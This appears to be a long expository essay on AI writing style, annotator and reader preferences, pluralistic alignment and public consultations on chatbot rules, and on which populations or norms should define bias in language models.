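A 2024 study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found that people with little interest in poetry liked a chatbot's verse. According to *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024), ChatGPT-3.5 wrote five poems in the style of each of ten poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky. Participants did slightly worse than chance at telling these from real poems by the same poets, and tended to rate the chatbot's poems higher. About 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less. Porter and Machery suggested that the AI poems were easier to understand, since participants more often said that a human poem "doesn't make sense".

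Davis, a computer scientist, read the whole collection and found the chatbot's poems banal and monotonous. He set aside one that copied the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. Of the other 49, 42 consisted of four-line stanzas, and almost all used the same few rhyme schemes. A simple rule based on these forms correctly classified about 88% of the collection. Participants in the rating experiment saw only five AI poems each, so they had less chance to notice the pattern. Davis grants that preferring a cheerful, shallow poem "may be perfectly reasonable", and suspects that Kipling or Longfellow would have done better with these readers than Eliot or Plath.

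Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, found a similar divide in five earlier collections of stories and ratings. Business students preferred the AI texts in 58% of comparisons, literature students in 23%, and two panels of literary experts in 13% and 2%. Lay readers' choices depended more on sentence structure and readability, while experts' choices depended more on theme, rhythm and changes of emotion. But the panels also read different texts. The business students compared a small model's film synopses with those of average writers, while one expert panel compared AI stories with fiction from *The New Yorker*. Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence that the readers themselves differ, because both of its panels judged the same passages.

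Readers without literary training sometimes prefer human writing to AI writing. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers were pleasantly surprised by the AI translations but still generally preferred the human ones.

### Grammar compared within a genre

Researchers can also measure style without asking anyone which text is better. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) used 12,000 English texts, including news, fiction, academic writing and podcast transcripts. They gave six models the first 500 or so words of each text and asked for 500 more in the same style. They compared each continuation with the next 500 words of the original by counting 66 features of grammar and vocabulary.

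GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", 5.3 times as often as the human writers. It used nominalizations, which are nouns such as "development" made from verbs or adjectives, 2.1 times as often. Llama 3's base models were much closer to the human rates than its chat models, so the training that turned them into chat models probably introduced much of the difference.

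Not every difference is a fault. GPT-4o used the passive voice without a named agent about half as often as people did, and many editors would welcome that.

The genre of the comparison text matters because style varies with register. GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as the human writers did, and the word appeared in 23% of its texts. Reinhart and colleagues note that many of the words models overuse are unremarkable in fiction but conspicuous in news or academic prose. Comparing all of a model's output with novels would therefore hide much of the overuse, while comparing its fiction with news reports would exaggerate it.

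The signs of machine writing also vary with genre. In scientific writing, *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) associates models with more negations and adverbial clauses, and human authors with more compounds and dates. Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, compared six models with *New York Times* journalists within a single genre. This makes professional writers the reference, which suits newspaper articles but not necessarily readers' letters to the editor.

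### Chat replies and chat messages

Reinhart and colleagues' collection includes no chat messages, the human genre that a chatbot's replies most resemble on the screen. Comparing the replies with chat messages could considerably change the measured skew, for example in the rate of nominalizations.

| Human text used for comparison | Nominalizations per 1,000 words | Chatbot's rate as a multiple |
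|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 5 | 6 |
| News articles | 15 | 2 |
| Academic articles | 40 | 0.75 |

The same 400-word explanation of tax uses too many nominalizations by the standard of chat or news and too few by the standard of academic prose. Chat messages are a reasonable reference when a user makes small talk. But people rarely text each other explanations that long, and a model that matched their style might leave out half of the content. A letter from an accountant to a client would be a better reference. The choice should depend on what the reply is for, even though every reply appears in the same chat window.

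Another complaint, that models adapt too little, depends less on the choice of genre. In Carnegie Mellon University's *A new study identifies differences between human and AI-generated text*, Reinhart says that models "write a certain way" and don't necessarily adapt to the situation. His team gave models 500 words of each text to imitate, and the models still tended toward dense, noun-heavy prose.

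People's style varies even within a single text, so *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) scales the gap between a model and a person by the usual variation between two consecutive stretches of human text. A small gap matters less if people's style commonly shifts as much from one page to the next.

When someone asks a chatbot to edit a draft, the natural reference is that person's own writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models making "minimal" edits still cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%, while people revising essays typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. A reader might prefer the edited essay even though it isn't what its author asked for.

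### How a taste for familiar text narrows the output

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer an explanation for why preference training makes prose more uniform. They argue that annotators tend to prefer familiar, predictable text, which they call typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people like things they have met before and judge easily processed statements more favorably. In the researchers' model, the score r that a reply y receives for a prompt x is

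r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + noise

Here r_true is how well the reply does its job, and π_ref is the probability that the base model gives it, which serves as a measure of how typical the text is. The weight α is positive if annotators favor typical text. If β is the weight of the penalty for straying from the base model, optimal training gives equally good replies probabilities proportional to

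π_ref(y | x)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose a base model tells three equally funny jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, γ is 3, and the model tells the most typical joke 78% of the time. Lowering β to 0.1 raises that share to 95%. Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all told the same joke about coffee.

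To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a public collection of rated answers. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The more typical reply tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 when one base model was used to measure typicality and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

The test is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Equally correct replies can differ in clarity or organization, so annotators may have been rewarding those qualities, which happen to accompany typical wording. The researchers also measured typicality per token (a word or part of a word), whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole reply. Using 0.57 in the formula would therefore greatly overstate the narrowing for a long reply.

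*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models produce more varied text than the human writing they are meant to match. For models that produce too little variety, Zhang and colleagues suggest asking for several answers with their probabilities, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this worked about as well as simply asking for many answers, or worse.

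If typicality bias is a general human trait, a developer can't remove it by hiring annotators from another country or using customers' ratings. Trained writers might be more useful, since those in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study penalized clichés.

### Habits in current models' prose

Annotators' taste may not explain every habit. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) attributes em dashes and formulaic transitions to training on text formatted with headings and bullet points. On this account, a model told to write plain paragraphs still divides its text into sections, but with dashes.

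Complaints about the newest models come mostly from individual users. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of such complaints and of research, includes a September 2026 post about ChatGPT's repeated connectors and its habit of contrasting one thing with another, as well as a post pointing out that people use such contrasts too. Many of these posts don't identify the exact model or give the full prompt, so they are more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating how common a habit is.

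*Not X, but When* (2026) examines one of these habits, the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", in five commercial models. The study compares the models with a human reference and also assesses whether each contrast suits its context. A model could use the construction as often as people do, but in the wrong contexts. For example, "The meeting is not on Monday but on Tuesday" helps a reader who expected Monday, but the contrast is pointless if nobody had mentioned Monday.

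Imitation doesn't remove a model's own style. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) tested six models imitating individual reviewers and found that each model's reviews still formed a recognizable group.

### One passage or a hundred

The best argument for relying on experts is that they read enough to notice repetition. "The camaraderie was palpable", a sentence GPT-4o wrote in Reinhart and colleagues' study, may please someone who reads it once, but an editor who sees it in fifty manuscripts will be tired of it. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that models used a smaller vocabulary than people and repeated phrases more. "One of the most" appeared 2,787 times in its large collection of model text and 870 times in the human collection.

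Such repetition affects more than individual readers. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analyzed more than 880,000 texts and found that language models were making people's writing styles more alike without changing the overall meaning.

But noticing repetition may depend more on exposure to AI prose than on literary training. The trained writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study made about 51 comparisons each, while the general readers made about 18, so part of the gap between the panels could come from how much AI prose they had read. Exposure isn't always enough, though. In the 2026 study, frequent users of AI were no better than others at recognizing the AI translations.

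The case for ordinary readers is that most text is written for them. People reading a product description or a meeting summary usually want clarity, and familiar wording helps. A novelist's dislike of AI-written titles for medical papers would be a poor reason to change them, since 21 raters in *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?* chose such titles over the published ones 61.8% of the time.

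Most tests of ordinary readers' preferences use short texts. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI passages. FlowingData (2026) objects that the quiz used isolated passages, which don't require a writer to stay coherent for long. Such passages also don't show whether readers would still like the style after reading it for a month. Researchers could test this by giving ordinary readers twenty replies from the same model and asking whether they want to read more.

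Even that would miss repetition across users. A thousand people may each enjoy the same coffee joke without knowing that the others got it too, so the developer has to compare replies to find the repetition.

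## Public consultations and pluralistic alignment

When two groups disagree about the same text, as the trained writers and general readers did, a developer can average their votes or follow one group. Pluralistic alignment means reflecting the disagreement instead. Researchers in this field more often name the people whose judgments they rely on. Two AI companies have also asked members of the public what rules their chatbots should follow.

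### Three ways to answer one question

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralism. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In its invented figures, 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want to keep the current rules.

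A model with Overton pluralism covers every reasonable answer, so its reply would describe all three positions. The name comes from the Overton window, which in political science is the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.

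A model with steerable pluralism follows a perspective that someone specifies. If a user asks it to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, it should reason consistently from that priority, whether or not most residents share it.

A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as a specified population does. Asked 100 times, it would choose the broad expansion about 50 times, the exemptions 30 times and the current rules 20 times. Survey tests such as OpinionQA measure how closely a model's distribution of answers matches a population's.

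Each kind of pluralism has a weakness. Overton pluralism can create false balance if the model gives a poorly supported view as much space as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that models do this badly. Steering requires someone to decide which perspectives a model may adopt. A distributional model repeats harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. It also needs a target population, and Sorensen and colleagues leave open who that should be for a general chatbot such as ChatGPT.

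They also found that ordinary training moves models away from distributional pluralism. On questions from international surveys, the Jensen-Shannon distance between Americans' answers and the model's was 0.37 for a base Llama 2 model and 0.53 for its chat version. For Google's Gemma, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52.

For Overton pluralism, Wu and Bodhwani propose two measures:

coverage = supported views in the reply / all supported views

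validity = supported views in the reply / all views in the reply

Suppose a reply on car-free streets describes the broad expansion, the exemptions, a toll and a ban on private cars, but nobody surveyed supports the toll or the ban. Its coverage is 2/3, and its validity is 1/2 because only two of the four positions have support. If only coverage were measured, a model could get a perfect score by listing every position it can generate.

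### Whose judgments define success

The three kinds of pluralism describe what a model should do with disagreement, but not whose disagreement it is. Wu and Bodhwani therefore also classify studies by their human reference, which can be an aggregate population, a country or region, or a subgroup such as people over 65. Of the 70 works they reviewed, all available by October 14, 2026, only 29 specified both a kind of pluralism and a human reference grounded in data. Some of these belong in more than one cell of the table, so the table has 38 entries.

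| | Aggregate population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

None of the 29 tested whether a model covers the views that people in a particular country or subgroup consider reasonable. The Overton window differs between countries, for example on public health insurance, so a reply that covers the reasonable views in one country may leave some out, or include a fringe one, in another.

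The empty cell for steering toward an aggregate population is less informative. Wu and Bodhwani say it depends on their coding rules, because a perspective such as "put safety first" doesn't have to belong to any population. They also caution that the counts cover only the works they selected, not the whole field.

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), one of the four Overton entries, trains a single small model to present several perspectives. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, used separate models of different communities and needed another model to merge their answers.

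Even an aggregate population can mean several things. If a population divides into groups that don't overlap, its answer is the weighted sum of the groups' answers:

P(y | x) = Σ w_g P(y | x, g)

Here P(y | x, g) is the share of group g that gives answer y to question x, and w_g is the group's share of the population. Suppose 80% of people in the city center and 40% in the suburbs want the broad expansion. The city's chatbot works in only one of the languages spoken there, and people in the center use it more.

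| Population | Live in the center | Live in the suburbs | Want the broad expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All residents | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| Speakers of the chatbot's language | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| The chatbot's users | 75% | 25% | 70% |

A model that says "expand broadly" 60% of the time says it 10 points too often if the reference population is the residents, the right amount if it is the speakers, and 10 points too rarely if it is the users. The calculation also assumes that suburban users think like other suburban residents. If they are younger and drive less, reweighting a survey of residents won't give the right figure, so the developer has to survey users directly.

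A target based on users leaves out people who don't use the model but are affected by it. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, call them indirect stakeholders and give the example of patients whose doctor uses a model to help take clinical notes. If the city council used its chatbot to draft a traffic plan, delivery drivers from the next town would also be indirect stakeholders.

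### An exact match that fails both groups

A model that matches a whole population may still misrepresent its groups, as the earlier example of a product's users showed. Wu and Bodhwani describe a more extreme case and measure it with the total variation distance between two sets of answers:

TV = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The sum runs over all possible answers. The result is the share of answers that would have to change to make the two sets identical, so 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. In their invented example, two groups of equal size choose between options A and B, and the model assigns each group the other's choices.

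| | People choosing A | Model choosing A | TV distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Second group | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Both together | 50% | 50% | 0 |

A developer who checked only the total could not distinguish this model from one that got both groups right.

The distance can also be small when the model leaves out an opinion entirely. If people split 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers and the model splits 70%, 30% and 0%, the distance is only 0.1, yet the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose.

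### Fifteen hundred people rate 21 models

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In late 2023, the participants talked to 21 models about subjects they chose, including some that mattered to them and some that people around them disagreed about. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset links 8,011 conversations to the participants' profiles.

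The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. One small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this may be chance, since random samples of 100 people could hardly separate the top ten models. Participants also marked down refusals and preferred somewhat longer answers, so the ratings reflect more than values, although such features explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

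Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. The US sample as a whole tended to rate the chosen model higher when the group was 100 white Americans than when it was a representative 100, but participants who weren't white rated it lower. The average rose because white participants, the larger group, gained more in total than the others lost.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how a developer combines the ratings. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas for this. If j₁ to j_n are the ratings of n people, then

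welfare = ( (1/n) Σ jᵢ^(1−α) )^(1/(1−α))

When α = 0, the formula gives the ordinary average. As α grows, low ratings count for more, until only the least satisfied person matters. Suppose three people rate one model 90, 90 and 30, and another model 65, 65 and 65. The first model has the higher average, 70 to 65. When α = 1, the formula gives the geometric mean, and the second model scores higher, 65 to about 62. Only α differs between the two comparisons, so the developer could not determine which α to use by surveying more people.

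In the US sample, no model had more than a 45% chance of being a participant's favorite when shown with three others picked at random. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone. But participants who preferred another model may have rated the most popular one only slightly lower, so they were not necessarily unhappy with it.

The participants were English speakers who take paid tasks on the recruitment site Prolific, and the sample leans white, Western and educated. The project supplied data that others can train models on, but did not change any model itself. Researchers at Meta later used the data to expose a problem with such datasets.

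### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked the public to write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic already trained its models by Constitutional AI, but its own employees had compiled the constitution, the list of principles used in that method. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) describes the consultation as a response to the "outsized role" that developers play in choosing a model's values.

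In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe how a sample of 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, used Polis, a website for large online discussions. Participants voted on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that training couldn't fulfill, leaving 275 statements.

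Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to their votes. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement:

consensus = P(agree | first group) × P(agree | second group)

The product penalizes a statement that one group dislikes, even if that group is small. Suppose the larger group makes up two thirds of the participants. A statement supported by everyone in that group and 70% of the smaller group has 90% support overall but scores only 0.70. A statement with 86% support in each group scores 0.74. The researchers set the cutoff at about 0.72 to get 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. Only the second statement would be included, even though it has less support overall.

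*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this objection by protecting the smaller of the two groups that Polis found, but it does not protect a minority spread across both. If 5% of each group rejected a principle and everyone else supported it, the principle would score 0.90, even if it affected that 5% most.

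The scoring also removes disagreement from the constitution. One proposal put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both failed because the groups didn't agree on them, so the constitution doesn't mention that conflict. Wu and Bodhwani warn against assuming that a collective constitution preserves the range of opinion behind it.

Anthropic trained two small test models that differed only in their constitutions, which were lists of principles from the company and from the public. About half of the public's list overlapped with the company's, but the public's list emphasized impartiality and access for people with disabilities more. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the improvement was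 particularly large for disability.

On OpinionQA, however, its answers were 2 to 3 points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which wouldn't answer surveys as they would. A developer would count this result as a loss if judging the model by the participants' opinions, but as a success if judging it by their instructions.

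The sample included only people who had recently both read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In pilots without this filter, many participants were confused and wrote off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would do little harm because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but that left 42% who had not. The survey company could not balance the sample by race, and nobody outside the United States took part.

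### Answers that nobody offers

Polis let participants write their own statements, but in most preference training people can only choose among answers a model has written. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025), a study led by Meta, gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, a religious user has to choose one of them, and the developers don't learn that she wanted a reply that drew on her faith.

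To find out how often this happens, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, each with four replies, and picked a favorite reply to each request. The researchers had prepared three of the four replies. Often one expressed traditional values, one secular values and one a balance of the two. Other sets contrasted self-expression with economic and physical security, which researchers on the World Values Survey call "survival" values. Opinions varied widely within every country.

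The 21 models that answered the same requests did not vary much. In English, almost all of their scores leaned toward secular and self-expression values, and only 41% of participants' scores lay within the models' range. In Hindi, some models moved toward traditional and survival values. The comparison is approximate because people chose among prepared replies, while the models wrote freely and GPT-4o classified their replies.

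When a model wrote four replies independently, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases on average, and survival values in 30%. Zhang and colleagues raised these figures to 60% and 53% by having the model write all four replies at once and telling it to make them "represent diverse values".

They then tried to teach Llama models each set of values, using opening messages from PRISM. With PRISM's original replies, the fine-tuned models expressed the intended values hardly more than before, even though 21 different models had written those replies. With the more varied replies, the fine-tuned models beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The experiment shows that models can learn a preference once the replies allow people to express it. Because GPT-4o acted as the annotators, the experiment does not show that real users would like the fine-tuned models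 better.

The researchers used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The dataset does not cover China, Indonesia or any African country. A model still writes the options, and in the earlier test it still left out traditional values in 40% of the sets. The study directly produced the dataset and the experimental Llama models, and it reports no change to a Meta product.

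### OpenAI's rules and the public's rankings

OpenAI has used a consultation to revise its published rules, the Model Spec. In February 2025 it mentioned pilot studies with about 1,000 people. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey that August of about as many people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States.

Without having read the Model Spec, each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible replies to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a model based on GPT-5 rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

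The 80% agreement is hard to interpret as public approval of the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from human preferences, which probably influenced its interpretation of the Model Spec. Its rankings may therefore have matched the participants' partly because it had learned what people like. OpenAI also chose the prompts and generated the replies, though it tried to make three of the four replies reflect different realistic opinions.

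A researcher and an automated system turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI adopted some for the next version of the Model Spec, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or as impractical. It did not ask the participants whether the proposals reflected what they meant.

OpenAI had a reason not to follow the rankings automatically. Participants judged single replies, and a reply that helps one person write a persuasive political message may look harmless even if the same rule would let someone produce a million such messages. But this means that the public only advised the company on its decisions. People who could not read English had no say, although participants could write their explanations in their own language. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms the company is still investing in.

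### Small groups and group labels

Global consultations of this size contain few people from most countries. If a third of OpenAI's 1,000 participants lived in the United States, the other 18 countries had an average of about 37 each. With 37 people, the margin of error on an evenly split yes-or-no question is about 16 percentage points. It would be larger for most of OpenAI's prompts, because each person reviewed only some of them. Dividing the 37 by age or religion would leave groups too small for reliable estimates.

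Statisticians can make estimates for small groups more stable by pulling each one toward the average of similar groups, a technique called partial pooling. Wu and Bodhwani accept this if researchers state their assumptions. The main assumption is that the small group resembles the others, but researchers are often trying to find out whether it does.

A developer who lacks data on a group may be tempted to tell the model to answer as one of its members. Wu and Bodhwani object that a model can respond strongly to a label such as "Russian" by exaggerating what sets the group apart. They propose checking whether the label brings the model closer to the group's real answers:

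improvement = distance from the group without the label − distance with the label

When Durmus and colleagues asked their model to answer as a Russian about sex between unmarried adults, the gap between its answer and the real Russian figure grew from about 30 points to about 43.

Some of the 2026 work in Wu and Bodhwani's review addresses this problem. Cultural Divergence Preservation, a method for testing simulated survey respondents, measures both whether a model makes countries too similar (flattening) and whether it makes them too different (caricature). PLURAL, a global dataset on values, is part of the research on steering models by country.

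Wu and Bodhwani also recommend testing models on questions that different groups answer in much the same way. If people in the center and the suburbs are equally keen on later buses, a model that gives them different answers when it is told where they live is showing a disagreement that doesn't exist.

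## Whether any population can settle what counts as bias

Developers can use polls and consultations to learn what a group of people thinks, but not to establish that a model ought to agree with them. Philosophers approach that question by asking what "bias" means, and several start from the idea that a bias is a departure from a standard. On that view, a charge of bias is justified only if the standard is justified.

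### Statistical, moral and legal standards

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias neutrally, as deviation from a standard. The standard may be a statistical one, such as the true figure for a population, a moral norm, or a law. In the figures they cite, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions are statistically biased because they are far from the population's roughly equal split. Whether either is morally biased depends on how people came to hold those jobs. Danks and London find it reasonable to be more suspicious of the engineering figure, because workplaces have a history of discriminating against women.

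Another of their examples is a self-driving car that learns only from traffic in Pittsburgh. The car may show no statistical bias when compared with driving in Pittsburgh, but a comparison with driving across the United States would show that it has picked up one city's habits. If the company intends to sell the car nationwide, the national comparison is the relevant one.

A statistical standard is a figure for a particular population, so "the model says yes too often" is neither true nor false until someone names the population. A factual standard doesn't need a population, since a false statement stays false even if most people believe it. Many moral standards don't need one either, such as the principle that a court should treat a statement the same way whichever of two dialects it is made in.

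Some moral standards refer to a population. If a public broadcaster ought to reflect the range of opinion in its country, for example, we have to poll the country to check whether it does. But the poll matters only because of that moral premise, which no poll can establish.

Standards of bias can also conflict. Danks and London imagine a program that helps allocate health care. Its developers might think the present distribution is unjust and deliberately train the program on data that reflect a fairer one. The program would be statistically biased so that it could be morally unbiased. Conversely, Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, imagines an evaluator who removes every sign of gender from applications to a mathematics program and looks only at test scores. If women score lower because they had less access to test preparation, this apparently neutral procedure still puts them at a disadvantage.

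Danks and London conclude that an accusation of bias is "uninformative" on its own. It doesn't specify the standard, the size of the deviation from it, or whether the deviation is objectionable.

### Kelly's account and its critics

Kelly (2022) argues in *Bias* that an objectionable bias involves a systematic departure from an objective norm or standard of correctness. People who disagree about the norm will therefore disagree about the bias, and each side will tend to see the other as biased. Paul Graham and his Nigerian critics could have agreed on the counts of "delve" and still disagreed about whose formal English an email should follow.

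Kelly concedes that some systematic errors, such as always making the same mistake in long division, don't seem to be biases. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds the case of a basketball referee who misapplies a rule in the same way to both teams, which makes him incompetent but not partial. A chatbot that puts "delve" into everyone's abstracts is like this referee, and its problem is better called a bad habit than a bias. A model that rates a statement lower when it is in African American English is like a referee who favors one team. Kelly replies that he is making a loose concept more precise for use in theory, so his account may depart from ordinary usage in marginal cases.

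Johnson defends a neutral account, on which a bias is whatever leads a system to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. Human vision, for example, assumes that light comes from above. Learning algorithms also need assumptions to predict anything about cases they haven't seen. On this account, every language model has biases, and asking for a model with none makes no sense. Kelly replies in *In Defense of Bias* that many standard cases of bias are not best understood this way. Berker (2025) criticizes Kelly in *Comments on Kelly* for giving the word a neutral sense at all.

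Both Kelly and Johnson need norms to identify the bad biases, so the dispute about the definition does not settle where those norms come from. An invented case helps compare four possible answers. A company uses a language model to rank job applications, and the model gives lower scores to people who write in a stigmatized dialect. The company's recruiters would have done the same.

### The people a system serves

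One answer looks to the users:

1. A tool exists to help the people who use it.
2. It works well when it does what they want.
3. Therefore, a model is biased only if it departs from what its users want.

This is plausible for matters of taste. If a law firm in Lagos likes "delve" in its letters, a reader in London has little reason to object. But in the hiring case the users are the recruiters, who are satisfied with the rankings. The argument implies that the model is unbiased, even though other people miss out on jobs because of its rankings.

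Users' preferences can also be a poor guide to what is good for them. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, gives several reasons in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). People sometimes want things that harm them, and some want to restrict or hurt others. People who have had few opportunities may also have learned to want less than they deserve. A user who asks for standard English because her teachers called her own English broken may be an example.

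A defender could count only what users would want if they were rational and well informed. Gabriel answers, following David Hume, that such people can still want to harm others. A recruiter could know everything about the dialect and still dislike its speakers. A better defense would let users decide only what affects nobody else. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly holds that a system works well when it responds to the needs of both users and society.

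### Everyone a system affects

Democratic theorists have long argued about who should have a vote, which they call the boundary problem. A group can't solve it by voting, because someone must first decide who votes. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle...*, quotes Frederick Whelan on this regress. A popular solution is the all-affected principle, which would apply to models as follows:

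1. People should have a say in decisions that affect their interests.
2. The standard that a developer builds into a model affects many people besides its users.
3. Therefore, the reference population is everyone the model affects.

The applicants now count as part of the affected population, but it is hard to say where that population ends. Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), pointed out that the definition is circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what the group decides, and that depends on who belongs to the group. To avoid this, he included everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which is practically everyone in the world. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading, but objects that the principle then can't draw boundaries, which was its original purpose. Nor could it help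 choose between Americans and Nigerians as the reference for a chatbot, because it would always select all of humanity.

*Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* narrows the principle by tying it to people's essential interests in self-development and self-determination. *The All Affected Principle* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) examines giving more weight to people with more at stake. Suppose a model mildly annoys 900 readers and threatens the job prospects of 100 applicants. With equal votes, the applicants have 10% of the total. If each applicant's vote counts 20 times as much as a reader's because their stake is 20 times as large, they have 69%. But someone has to choose the number 20, and a vote on it would again raise the question of how much each vote should count.

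A more basic objection is that being affected doesn't always entitle a person to a say. Laura Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?* (2024), cites Robert Nozick's example of a marriage proposal, where rejected suitors may be deeply affected but get no vote. Job candidates don't vote on whom a university hires either. *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* (2021) argues that three common justifications for the principle (protecting interests, self-government and welfare) fail to explain why affected people should be included.

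Defenders can make the weaker claim that decision makers should consider everyone's interests, even if only some people decide. Valentini finds this more plausible, but not in every case. She argues that people choosing a new colleague should treat candidates professionally and fairly but shouldn't otherwise consider their interests, because that would defeat the purpose of hiring. If she is right, the applicants' complaint against the model rests on a norm of fair hiring, and a single applicant's complaint would be just as valid. Valentini also notes that the right people can follow the right procedure and still reach the wrong decision.

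### People who know more

Experts are another possible reference:

1. Some people judge a given question more accurately than others.
2. A model should follow the most accurate judgment available.
3. Therefore, the reference population is the people with the relevant expertise.

Experts work best as a reference population when something other than their agreement can show who is right. Doctors are a good reference for diagnosis because later tests can confirm or refute what they conclude. But the standard is then the patient's actual disease. If a model disagrees with a panel of doctors and gets the disease right, it is skewed relative to the panel, but the skew is not a flaw.

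Expertise can come from experience as well as from training. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests choosing the annotators whom a potential harm would affect most directly, partly because they tend to know more about it. If most annotators fail to notice a form of discrimination, a developer who gives all their judgments equal weight will train a model that misses it too. In the hiring case, speakers of the dialect could explain that the recruiters mistook its ordinary grammar for carelessness.

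Moral questions are harder because people disagree about who the experts are. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, mentions a similar difficulty in politics, where someone would have to decide how much competence a voter needs. Gabriel adds the political philosopher John Rawls's argument that reasonable people hold different beliefs about how to live, and that evidence and reasoning alone are unlikely to bring them together. So even a developer who had found the true moral theory would be imposing it on people who rejected it.

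Supporters of rule by experts can rightly reply that majorities impose their values too. This is a reason to limit what either group may impose, but it gives experts no special authority.

### Norms for the system's role

The last answer does without a reference population. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend a version of it:

1. People form preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are evidence about the right standard and can't themselves be the standard.
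2. Which standard is right for a system depends on its role.
3. Therefore, a model should meet the norms suited to its role, and a systematic departure from them can be a bias whatever any population prefers.

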